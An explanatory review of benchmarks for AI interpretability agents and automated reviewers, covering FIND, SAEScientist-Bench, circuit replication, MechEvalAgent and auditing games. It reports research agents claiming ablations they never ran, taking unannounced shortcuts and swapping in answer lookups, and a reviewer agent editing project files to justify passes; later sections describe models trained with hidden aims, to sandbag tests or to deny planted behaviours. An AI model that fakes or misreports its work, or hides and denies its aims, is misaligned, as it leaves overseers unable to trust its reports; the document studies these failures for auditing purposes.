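*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on more than 2,000 functions that resemble components of trained networks. The agent can run a function on any input but can't see its code. The researchers wrote the functions themselves, so they knew the right answers. The agent also couldn't recall the answers from a published account, a problem that Haklay and colleagues ran into with well-known circuits.

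| Type of function | Example | How the team graded the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | ax + b, but with random values in one interval | Compared the output of the agent's code with the function's |
| String | Reverse a word, then replace a letter | Checked whether the agent's code gave identical results on ten inputs; also graded the description |
| Concept | High values for words to do with road transport | A judge model used the description to pick the matching word out of three |
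| Factual | Country to capital, except in South America | A judge model used the description to pick the matching input and output out of three pairs |

The concept functions stand in for neurons. Behind each one is a language model, Vicuna-13B, with instructions to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. If p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gives to these answers, the function returns

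s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

Some of these functions respond to two unrelated concepts, like a polysemantic neuron.

The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It wrote accurate code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its written descriptions of the string functions scored 82%, but that test involved choosing among only three options, so a vague description can pass. Agents built on Llama 2 often made up a function's output instead of running the function.

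GPT-4's search was too narrow. It tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. When the team gave it ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, its success rate on concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. It also scored 89% when it saw only the function's values for those ten words, so running experiments did not improve the result. Experiments did help with factual functions, raising the success rate from 74% with the examples alone to 92%.

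The agents also missed small regions where a function behaves differently, and the grading could miss such errors too. One numeric function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 between about x = 4 and x = 8. GPT-4 measured it at every whole number from −50 to 50, so the drop was in its data, but it reported that the drop came between −6 and 0. FIND accepts code if

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1

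where f is the true function and g is the agent's version. For GPT-4's code, this works out at about 0.04. The code passes because it is wrong on only about 12 of the 256 units that the test covers.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but working out an unknown system from experiments is still hard. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to rebuild hardware circuits that they can test only through the pins. GPT-6-Astra fully succeeded in 20 of 54 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 21.

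### Choosing one feature out of 131,072

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had agents search inside a real language model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had already built an agent that finds features on request, but they judged its choices mostly by activation and had no reference features to compare them with.

Each of the 20 tasks names a concept and a layer, either 9 or 20. The 17 concepts, three of which appear at both layers, include six languages, cats, gardening advice, and kinds of text such as job postings, tax filings and clinical symptom reports. In each request, the agent can write up to 64 texts and ask either which features fire most strongly on them or how strongly certain features fire. It has no internet access. It can make any number of requests within an hour, and then submits one feature.

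The evaluator has eight texts that express the concept, eight that are easy to confuse with it, such as English sentences about Portuguese, and four unrelated ones. A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three highest token activations. The evaluator then calculates three scores:

Rank = 100 × 2 r_ref / (r + r_ref)

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 AUC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

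Here r is the feature's average position when all 131,072 features are sorted by activation on the eight matching texts, and r_ref is the reference feature's position. A rank score of 100 means the two features are equally prominent. AUC is the chance that a matching text activates the feature more than a non-matching one does. For steering, Gemma answers 20 ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in each answer. T is the average rating with steering, T_base the average without it, and T_random the average when the evaluator steers with a random direction of the same length. The overall score is the mean of the three scores.

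Ten agents each attempted every task three times:

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
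| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The order of the top three means little, because less than a point separates them and Kimi's score varied by about two points between runs. Kimi's overall score is 19.7 points below the reference, with steering accounting for 9.2 of those points, rank for 8.6 and selectivity for only 2.0. So the agents are good at finding features that respond to a concept, but these are often not the most active features and often have little effect on what Gemma writes.

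### From Portuguese texts to a submitted feature

For the Portuguese task, at layer 9, GPT-5.6 Sol began with eight Portuguese passages on different topics and asked for the 80 most active features on each. The feature it eventually submitted was in none of these lists. It then asked for the top 500 and added translations and texts about the language. In its ninth request, it compared three candidates. One of them was the reference feature, though Sol had no way of knowing this:

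| Text | Reference feature | Rejected candidate | Sol's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, about a Sunday morning | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese, booking a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English, about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
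| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

The rejected candidate doesn't fire on the restaurant booking. The reference feature fires more strongly on an English text about Portuguese than on either Portuguese text. Sol's choice fires on both Portuguese texts, though much more weakly than the reference feature, and it responds least overall to the other four texts. Finally, Sol extended "Obrigado" ("thank you") step by step into a full sentence, and the activation rose from 1.01 to 8.48. A list of Portuguese words reached only 2.58, so the feature seems to respond mainly to connected Portuguese text.

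On the evaluator's texts, Sol's feature separated Portuguese from everything else perfectly, as did the reference. It also steered slightly better, at 88.75 against 85.00. But its average position was 642.6, compared with 13 for the reference, so its rank score was

100 × 2 × 13 / (642.6 + 13) = 3.97

This reduced its overall score to 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the reference. Tan and colleagues conclude that such a feature is too weak to be the model's main representation of Portuguese. They may be right, but position 643 is still in the top 0.5% of the dictionary. Someone who wanted to detect Portuguese or make Gemma write it would have little reason to prefer the reference.

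Kimi K3 submitted the reference feature, after rejecting one candidate because it fired on English and Spanish and another because it fired on Catalan. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a third feature that also made Gemma write Portuguese. The other seven agents' features did not. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted the candidate that Sol had rejected.

### Good experiments, wrong conclusions

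Claude Opus 5 was among the seven, although its experiment was well designed. It wrote the same short passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English and measured its candidate feature on each. The feature scored 3.81 on Portuguese and 4.50 on English. That result should have ruled it out, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway and scored 13.9 overall.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature for clinical symptoms. It tested candidates on descriptions of patients with headaches and sore throats. As controls, it used a hospital's scheduling policy, a description of a drug's chemistry and a customer complaint, which eliminated several bad candidates. It also wrote a patient history that covered the man's job, family and allergies but no symptoms. The feature it preferred scored 70.25 on this history, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report. The feature apparently responds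 to the format of a clinical record, even without symptoms. When the evaluator steered Gemma with this feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

Agents sometimes found the right feature. Looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 found a candidate that fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat, but also at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 rejected the candidate and submitted the reference feature. Tan and colleagues say the candidate detects the letters "cat", but judging by their own data, it probably responds to much more. It has the same number as a layer-9 feature that Kimi K3 rejected in the Portuguese task, and that feature fired at 35.33 on an English text about shopping at a market, which doesn't contain "cat".

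Khan's agents often planned experiments that couldn't test their hypotheses. Here, Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 had the decisive measurement but misread it, as GPT-4 did with the numeric function in FIND. Tan and colleagues say that agents often misread results, but they give only individual cases and don't report how often it happened.

Finding candidates was rarely the main difficulty for the Claude models, according to their search records. Opus 5 came across the reference feature in 57 of its 60 investigations. It submitted that feature in 25 of them, tested it but chose another in 27, and never tested it in five. Sonnet 5 submitted the reference feature in 24 investigations but never tested it in 21. Agents that searched more did not always do better. Kimi K3 came first after testing an average of 32 features and writing 39 texts per task, while Opus 5 tested 80 features and Sol wrote 115 texts.

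### Features that respond but don't steer

An agent can read its measurements correctly and still choose a feature that barely affects the output, because a feature that detects a concept need not be an output feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles. They take the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most under the logit lens and calculate two scores:

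input score = share of the tokens that activate the feature most that are among those 20

output score = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

P is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", multiplied by a factor that falls as that token's rank gets worse.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. A layer-8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it makes the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school". A layer-22 feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

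Output scores are mostly near zero in the first half of the network. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so both layers in SAEScientist-Bench fall in that half, where most features are detectors. The Portuguese features are exceptions, but an agent can't recognize such exceptions from activations alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it.

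This makes the agents' low steering scores less surprising. Their interface reported activations and ranks but didn't let them steer, so the scores don't show whether an agent would test a causal claim properly if it could. Giving agents such a test would take little work, since the output score needs only one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

Discarding features with low output scores would probably improve SAE steering, though perhaps by less than Arad and colleagues suggest. They report that it makes steering two to three times better on an existing benchmark, AxBench, but they are comparing their results with the benchmark's published scores. In their own rerun, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

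### How fair is the comparison with the reference?

The table doesn't show how well an expert would do in an agent's position, because no person did the same search under the same conditions. For cats, Tan and colleagues used a feature that Neuronpedia offers for steering. For the other concepts, curators found candidates with 12 texts of their own, then checked them on the 20 texts that the evaluator later used for scoring. The agents never saw those 20 texts. The reference's near-perfect selectivity therefore partly reflects how the curators chose the features.

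The reference feature is also not always the best one available. For real estate listings, it scored 39.4 on steering. In seven of their nine runs, Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 chose a feature that scored 90.0, and Kimi K3 also chose one that scored 94.4. But 32.5% of the answers produced with the 90.0 feature were incoherent or badly repetitive, as were 52.5% of those produced with the 94.4 feature. The steering score doesn't penalize this, so a model can score very well even when its answers about real estate are incoherent or repetitive.

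GPT-4o rated the answers without being told which were steered, and it rated each set twice, in shuffled order. These precautions are sensible, and it is easy to tell whether an answer is in Portuguese. It is harder to judge how much an answer resembles a tax filing, and Tan and colleagues leave human checks for future work.

Steering strength is harder to assess. Tan and colleagues fixed the strength for each reference feature in advance. For an agent's feature, the evaluator tried 0.5 to 1.5 times that strength on five separate prompts, dropped any strength that produced broken text, and kept the one that produced the most keywords. If every strength failed, it tried weaker ones. This tuning should favour the agents, and if it does, the true gap in steering is larger than the measured gap.

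However, the range was centred on a strength chosen for a different feature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with few similar neighbours in the dictionary need stronger steering to produce the same effect, so some of the agents' features may have needed more than the evaluator allowed. Changing the strength can also change the kind of effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, a small Qwen model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a moderate strength, it began to talk like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. They also found that common checks for repetition and length did not flag text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.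 A fairer comparison would steer every feature, including the reference, over the same wide range of strengths and count only coherent answers.

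## How can an agent's findings be checked when there is no reliable answer key?

The benchmarks described so far come with reference answers that people prepared in advance, but an agent that studies an ordinary trained model usually has none. Researchers often use published research instead. They give the agent a circuit that human experts have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Haklay and colleagues tried this with six circuits and came to distrust the comparison, even though their agent did fairly well.

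### Reproducing six published circuits

The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gets 20 prompts for a task and the list of components that the earlier study found. It examines the components one at a time, starting with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten of the prompts. It then proposes several hypotheses and chooses experiments to tell them apart, often on prompts it writes itself. Its instructions also require activation patching. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components that have the same function, based on the descriptions, and describes each group.

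| Task | What the model must complete | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The name of the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | The last letter of an acronym such as "CEO" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
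| Coloured objects | The colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The first IOI list leaves out GPT-2's eight backup heads.

A judge model, GPT-5, reads the agent's descriptions and picks the published description that fits each one best. Haklay and colleagues report three measures:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose description the judge matches to the right published group.
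- Cluster functionality accuracy uses the descriptions of the agent's groups instead. For each group, it is the share of members that belong to the published group the judge picked. The final score is the average over groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, and counts the share of components in the overlap.

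Suppose that the experts put heads A, B and C in one group and D and E in another, while the agent's groups are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. The best pairing covers four of the five heads, so assignment accuracy is 80%. If the judge matches both group descriptions correctly, cluster functionality accuracy is

½ × (2/2 + 2/3) = 0.83

The agent's scores were fairly high, but it usually did not fully agree with the experts. The scores also can't be compared directly across circuits, because a judge that picked at random would be right half the time on Greater-Than, which has two groups, but only one time in seven on the Pythia circuit.

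For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and had it describe each component in a single attempt. This one-shot system did about as well as the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne got a similar result when they compared their agent with Delphi on SAE features. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the comparison with published answers did not detect what they added.

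### Doubtful labels in the answer key

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues labelled a head in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from a large collection of general text, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label has some basis, since a head that chose positions at random would pick the previous token far less often, and Tigges and colleagues were describing the head's role in IOI sentences. But an agent that accurately reported the mixed behaviour could lose marks for not matching the label.

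The entity-tracking circuit has a bigger problem of the same kind. Its prompts list which object is in which box and then ask what one of the boxes contains. The published account calls 40 of the heads "value fetchers", which attend to the right object and copy it to the output. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time. For five heads, a logit-lens reading of the output put a wrong object from the prompt first in more than half the cases. Individual heads differ widely:

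| Layer and head | Attends most to the right object | Output points to a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 5 | 90% | 0% |
| Layer 18, head 3 | 89% | 2% |
| Layer 24, head 5 | 17% | 66% |
| Layer 14, head 13 | 2% | 0% |

The label clearly doesn't describe every one of the 40 heads, but the scoring uses it as the right answer for all of them. The heads may still retrieve the right object together, and the logit lens can misrepresent a head's output.

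### Good research can go unrewarded

The IOI heads the agent studied included head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. The agent varied the verb, swapped the order of the names, and replaced the people with a company and its client. It concluded that the head copies the name of the person who isn't acting, and that it copies only human names. It also remarked, without evidence, that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense".

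The judge only picks the closest of six published descriptions. The claim about human names is unlikely to change that choice, so the agent would probably get the same score whether the claim was true or false. The remark about evolution doesn't lower its score either. Haklay and colleagues consider this kind of testing the agent's main advantage over the one-shot system, which can't follow up on a hypothesis, but none of their measures gives credit for it. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate the agents' experiments as well as their answers.

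### A circuit that Claude already knew

An agent can also get the right answer by remembering it, without doing any research. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without tools or internet access, it placed 16 of the 18 heads in the correct groups and made only two wrong additions. GPT-5 also remembered parts of the circuit, though it credited the work to Anthropic. Memory could affect the judging as well, because the agent's summary for the name mover begins with "Layer 9, Head 9" and a judge that remembers the circuit might recognize the head by its number.

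The agent's transcripts gave little sign that Claude effectively knew the answer. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task and rarely used the published terms, although the one-shot system did once describe a "name mover" pattern. Even with this knowledge, neither system reproduced the circuit perfectly, so an imperfect score is not evidence that an agent worked out the answer itself.

Guessing can look much the same. Claude said it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, but still outlined a plausible algorithm: link each object to its box, store the link, find the box in question, and retrieve its object. This resembles the published account, and a judge with only a few groups to choose from may match such a guess correctly.

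### What the noise experiment rules out

To find out whether the systems relied on memory for IOI, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned, so that a token might get another token's attention weight or probability, and mixed the two versions:

result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

They tested seven values of α, from 0 (all real) to 1 (all shuffled), with three random seeds each. Both systems' accuracy fell substantially when α was above 0.7 but hardly changed below that. So Claude wasn't simply reciting the circuit, because shuffling would not have lowered the accuracy of a recited answer.

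The small change at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. It could come from memory, but the real pattern may also still be visible. Suppose that a head gives "Mary" 0.80 of its attention and "store" 0.05, and that the shuffle swaps the two. At α = 0.7, the results are

Mary: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

store: 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.575

On this prompt, "store" gets the most weight. But the shuffle gives the most weight to a different word on each prompt, while the right name keeps a moderate weight on nearly all of them, so someone who compared ten prompts could still work out what the head does.

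The experiment also doesn't rule out that memory played a part when the results were clean. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. Claude may have followed that instruction when the results were nonsense and still used its memory to interpret results that made sense.

Benchmarks in other fields test for memorization more directly. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which has agents replicate astrophysics papers, also tests models without tools for running code, so they have to guess. They got fewer than 9% of the answers right. A similar run on IOI, with no experimental results, would show how high an agent can score from memory alone. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compares equally difficult tasks published before and after a model's training data ends, and finds no strong sign of memorization. The same comparison would be difficult with circuits because researchers have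 explained so few of them.

How much agents rely on memory can vary by task, so testing one task isn't enough. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents tried to rebuild three biological AI tools, and a judge searched 72 transcripts for details that the agents could not have found in their materials. It flagged 24 transcripts, 17 of them for a single tool. The noise results for IOI therefore don't show whether agents relied on memory for the other five circuits. Searching transcripts can't detect memories that the agent doesn't reveal, as happened with Claude. Khan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using circuits known by construction.

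### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The key and query matrices (KQ), which determine where a head attends, can be swapped separately from the value and output matrices (OV), which determine what it copies from there.

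For each swap, the team compares the model's next-token probabilities before (P) and after (Q). They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence D that ACDC uses:

JSD = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ averages the two swaps:

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

For example, if the KQ swap gives a divergence of 0.04 and the OV swap gives 0.09, the distance is ½ × (√0.04 + √0.09) = 0.25. The team measured this distance between every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts.

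They then used the silhouette score to rate a grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.10 and b = 0.25 scores 0.6. Scores near 1 mean that the head is much closer to its own group, and negative scores mean that it is closer to another one. The average over all heads is the score of the grouping:

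| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average (best) | One-shot, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

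Greater-Than is missing, probably because all eight of its heads belong to one published group and the score needs at least two.

The experts' groups beat random ones on every circuit, so the measure captures some of what people noticed about these heads. Both AI systems also beat random groups, but their average scores were close to zero, and even their best runs on entity tracking were negative. As on the earlier measures, the agent was not consistently ahead. The best runs on acronyms beat the experts, but that circuit has only eight heads, and the best score from many runs is partly due to luck.

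Haklay and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score to choose among several runs of the same system. To test this, they ranked the runs by silhouette score and by how well each run's groups matched the experts'. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2, between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other circuits, and 0.03 for IOI in Pythia. The score would have helped to choose a run in most cases, but not for IOI in Pythia. That circuit is difficult because four of its seven published groups contain only one head, which has no other members to be close to. The test is also somewhat circular, since it uses the experts' groups to validate a measure meant to replace them.

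More basically, the score measures only the groups, not the descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads together and still give a false account of what they do. The score also doesn't solve the memorization problem, because a model that recited the published IOI groups would get 0.21, well above the average run of either system.

Small distances can mislead too. *No Free Swap* (2026) exchanged single heads between similar layers of GPT-2 Medium, and all 80 swaps changed the output by a KL divergence of less than 0.005. The layers were chosen because they were already known to be interchangeable, so this result isn't typical. But a swap may also change little because neither head matters much on those prompts, or because other heads compensate, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. Conversely, two heads in distant layers may do the same job but need their inputs in different forms, so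 swapping them would change the output a lot. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it doesn't check how the agent reached its conclusions.

### Checking the research itself

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued that the main bottleneck was now reviewing agents' work and deciding whether to trust it. He said general coding agents could already carry out interpretability studies on request. He called the field "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many of the claims. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in science generally.

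Tan's group built an AI reviewer called MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe and test. Reviewers of scientific papers mostly read the text and seldom have time to run the code. MechEvalAgent, which is based on Claude Code, gets the research plan, the code and data, a guide to the code, and the final report. Separate agents then work through yes-or-no checklists on three subjects:

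| Subject | What the agents do | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Compare the plan, code, results and conclusions | The conclusions match the recorded results |
| Reproducibility | Run the code, then repeat the study in a new session | The new results are within 5% of the old ones |
| Generalization | Try the finding on another model, new data or a related task | At least one new example confirms the finding |

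The agent that repeats the study doesn't see the report, since it might otherwise copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. Another agent compares the two sets of results. The generalization test is easier to pass because the agent has three attempts to find a suitable new case and needs only one success.

Bai and colleagues used MechEvalAgent to review 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had replicated a known result, such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, it had investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten were code repositories from published human research. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a project failed a check if it failed that check in any review.

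### Claims that the code didn't support

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. This doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were irreproducible. Most projects faced ten reproducibility checks in each of three reviews, so even a rare mistake by the reviewer would often produce a failure. If each verdict had an independent 2% chance of being a false failure, the share of flawless projects that failed at least once would be

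1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

Some failures were also minor, such as repeated code or an error that the research agent fixed a few steps later. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by recording separately whether the code ran, what faults occurred, and whether the results agree with the paper.

The individual cases are more informative:

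| Project | Reported claim or test | What MechEvalAgent found |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, by an agent | The evidence "strongly supports" the circuit | The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance |
| Acronyms, by an agent | A correlation of 0.66 for the circuit | The figure was 0.72 on the full dataset; the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so |
| Unanswerable questions, by an agent | The circuit is important | Ablating it had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts |
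| Erasing concepts from a model, by people | The method withstands attacks | The code for the attacks was missing |

Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent in the IOI case drew its conclusion from memory. If so, it stuck to the published answer despite its own results, which Claude had not done in the noise experiment. Anyone who compared only the agent's final explanation with the published one might have judged it fully correct.

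Other agents claimed work they hadn't done. One "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the list it had been given, and another reported ablations that didn't appear in its code. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier post about the project, concludes that agents know words such as "ablation" and "causality" but often don't know what the procedures require. None of the 20 projects by agents passed the check for error bars or significance tests, and four of the ten repositories by human researchers also failed it.

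Agents also take unannounced shortcuts, like the one with 20 examples, outside interpretability. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, found that agents replicating machine-learning papers may use less data than they should, or replace a difficult component with a lookup function that already contains the answer. The code still runs and produces plausible numbers. Their remedy is to list the required data, components and measures before the agent starts, and then check the code against that list. For example, if a program runs out of memory, the agent is allowed to process fewer images at a time but not to shrink them. This works best when the requirements can be taken from a paper. For an open question, someone has to decide on them first.

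### How reliable is the reviewer?

Three members of the team reviewed the 30 projects with the same checklists, one person per project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. It took about half an hour for an agent's project and an hour for a human one, while the people averaged 2.2 hours. Overall, it agreed with them on more than 80% of verdicts. Some agreement would occur anyway, because most verdicts are passes. If the reviewer and the people each passed 75% of the checks at random, they would agree

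0.75² + 0.25² = 63%

of the time.

Agreement fell to about 45% when the AI reviewer could not run the code, whether it could read the code or only the report. Without a way to verify claims, it marked too many of them as failed.

The 51 additional failures are weaker evidence than they sound. Around 20 disagreements came from the check for redundant code, where MechEvalAgent and the people agreed on only 30% to 40% of projects. Most of these arose because MechEvalAgent objected to copied code that people accepted. The count is also hard to reconcile with the paper's averages per project, which would add up to about 137 additional failures. The people rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were Bai and colleagues themselves.

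Some of the disagreements between human and AI reviewers show what each is good at. A human reviewer criticized an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only because the first model failed to load. In another project, a person noticed that the support reported for a neuron, +0.13, came from one translation task, not the average over all tasks. MechEvalAgent missed this. Bai and colleagues would leave execution checks to AI and questions of novelty and interpretation to people. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a similar division for peer review.

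The generalization checks produced few failures, all in human repositories, often because the code was written for one type of model. People and MechEvalAgent also disagreed about what counts as generalizing. For one project, MechEvalAgent accepted as sufficient evidence that early layers had a similar role in a new model, but the human experts considered this evidence too superficial.

MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was supposed to detect. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so the team restricted its access and tracked changes to the files. The agent also tended to pass ambiguous checklist items, and sometimes altered code it should have copied exactly. Because the same model did the research and repeated it, a successful replication may only mean that the model made the same mistake twice. Bai and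 colleagues suggest using several different models.

Nobody knows how many errors both kinds of reviewer missed. A rough estimate is possible from the overlap, as when biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The people found 87 failures, MechEvalAgent found 118, and 67 were the same, which suggests a total of

87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

The two reviewers together found 138 failures, so about 15 would remain. But this assumes that every reported failure was real and that the reviewers' chances of finding one were independent. If some failures are hard for both to spot, the true number is higher. Tan acknowledged in his talk that his group doesn't know how to evaluate its evaluator. A first step could be to plant known errors in research projects and count how many the evaluator catches.

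## Do automated explanations help people find hidden faults in a model?

Planting an error and counting who finds it is also a way to test interpretability tools. Researchers train a fault or a hidden aim into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what it is, and compare how often they find it with a tool and without:

value of the tool = success rate with it − success rate without it

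The researchers know the right answer because they planted the fault, and finding faults is something people want from interpretability. But how much the tool helps depends heavily on what investigators can do without it. If they find the fault just as often by asking the model a few questions or searching its training data, a tool that reads activations adds nothing, however accurate its explanations are.

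### Trojans and auditing games

Casper, who had urged researchers to look for planted faults, ran such a test with colleagues in 2023 by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch. The trigger can be anything, so testing the network on more images may never reveal it. Nine methods each generated images meant to show what the network responds to, and people used these images to pick each trigger from a list. Even with the better methods, people picked the right trigger less than half the time on average. They did best when they had the images from all nine methods.

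Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic brought the idea to language models in 2025. Their model aimed to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with NLAs later looked for the same aim in Haiku 3.5. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. So access mattered, but the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than his team had realized. The NLA tests support this conclusion, since agents that could search the training documents found the invented study almost at once.

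However, talking to a model isn't always enough to find its faults. In another game from 2025, run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can rerun an AI agent as often as they like. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave Marks's model to an agent that could chat with it, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its investigations, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. But researchers can't tell from a single model whether a tool that helps find one fault will help find another.

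### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play an invented model, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many replies. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

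Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the team planted it in two ways and trained the model to deny it in two ways. The first planting method trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trained it on 40,000 documents describing invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked. To teach them denial, the team collected prompts that drew confessions, had a language model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained on the rewritten replies. The stricter method also penalized the original confessions, and those models confessed even less.

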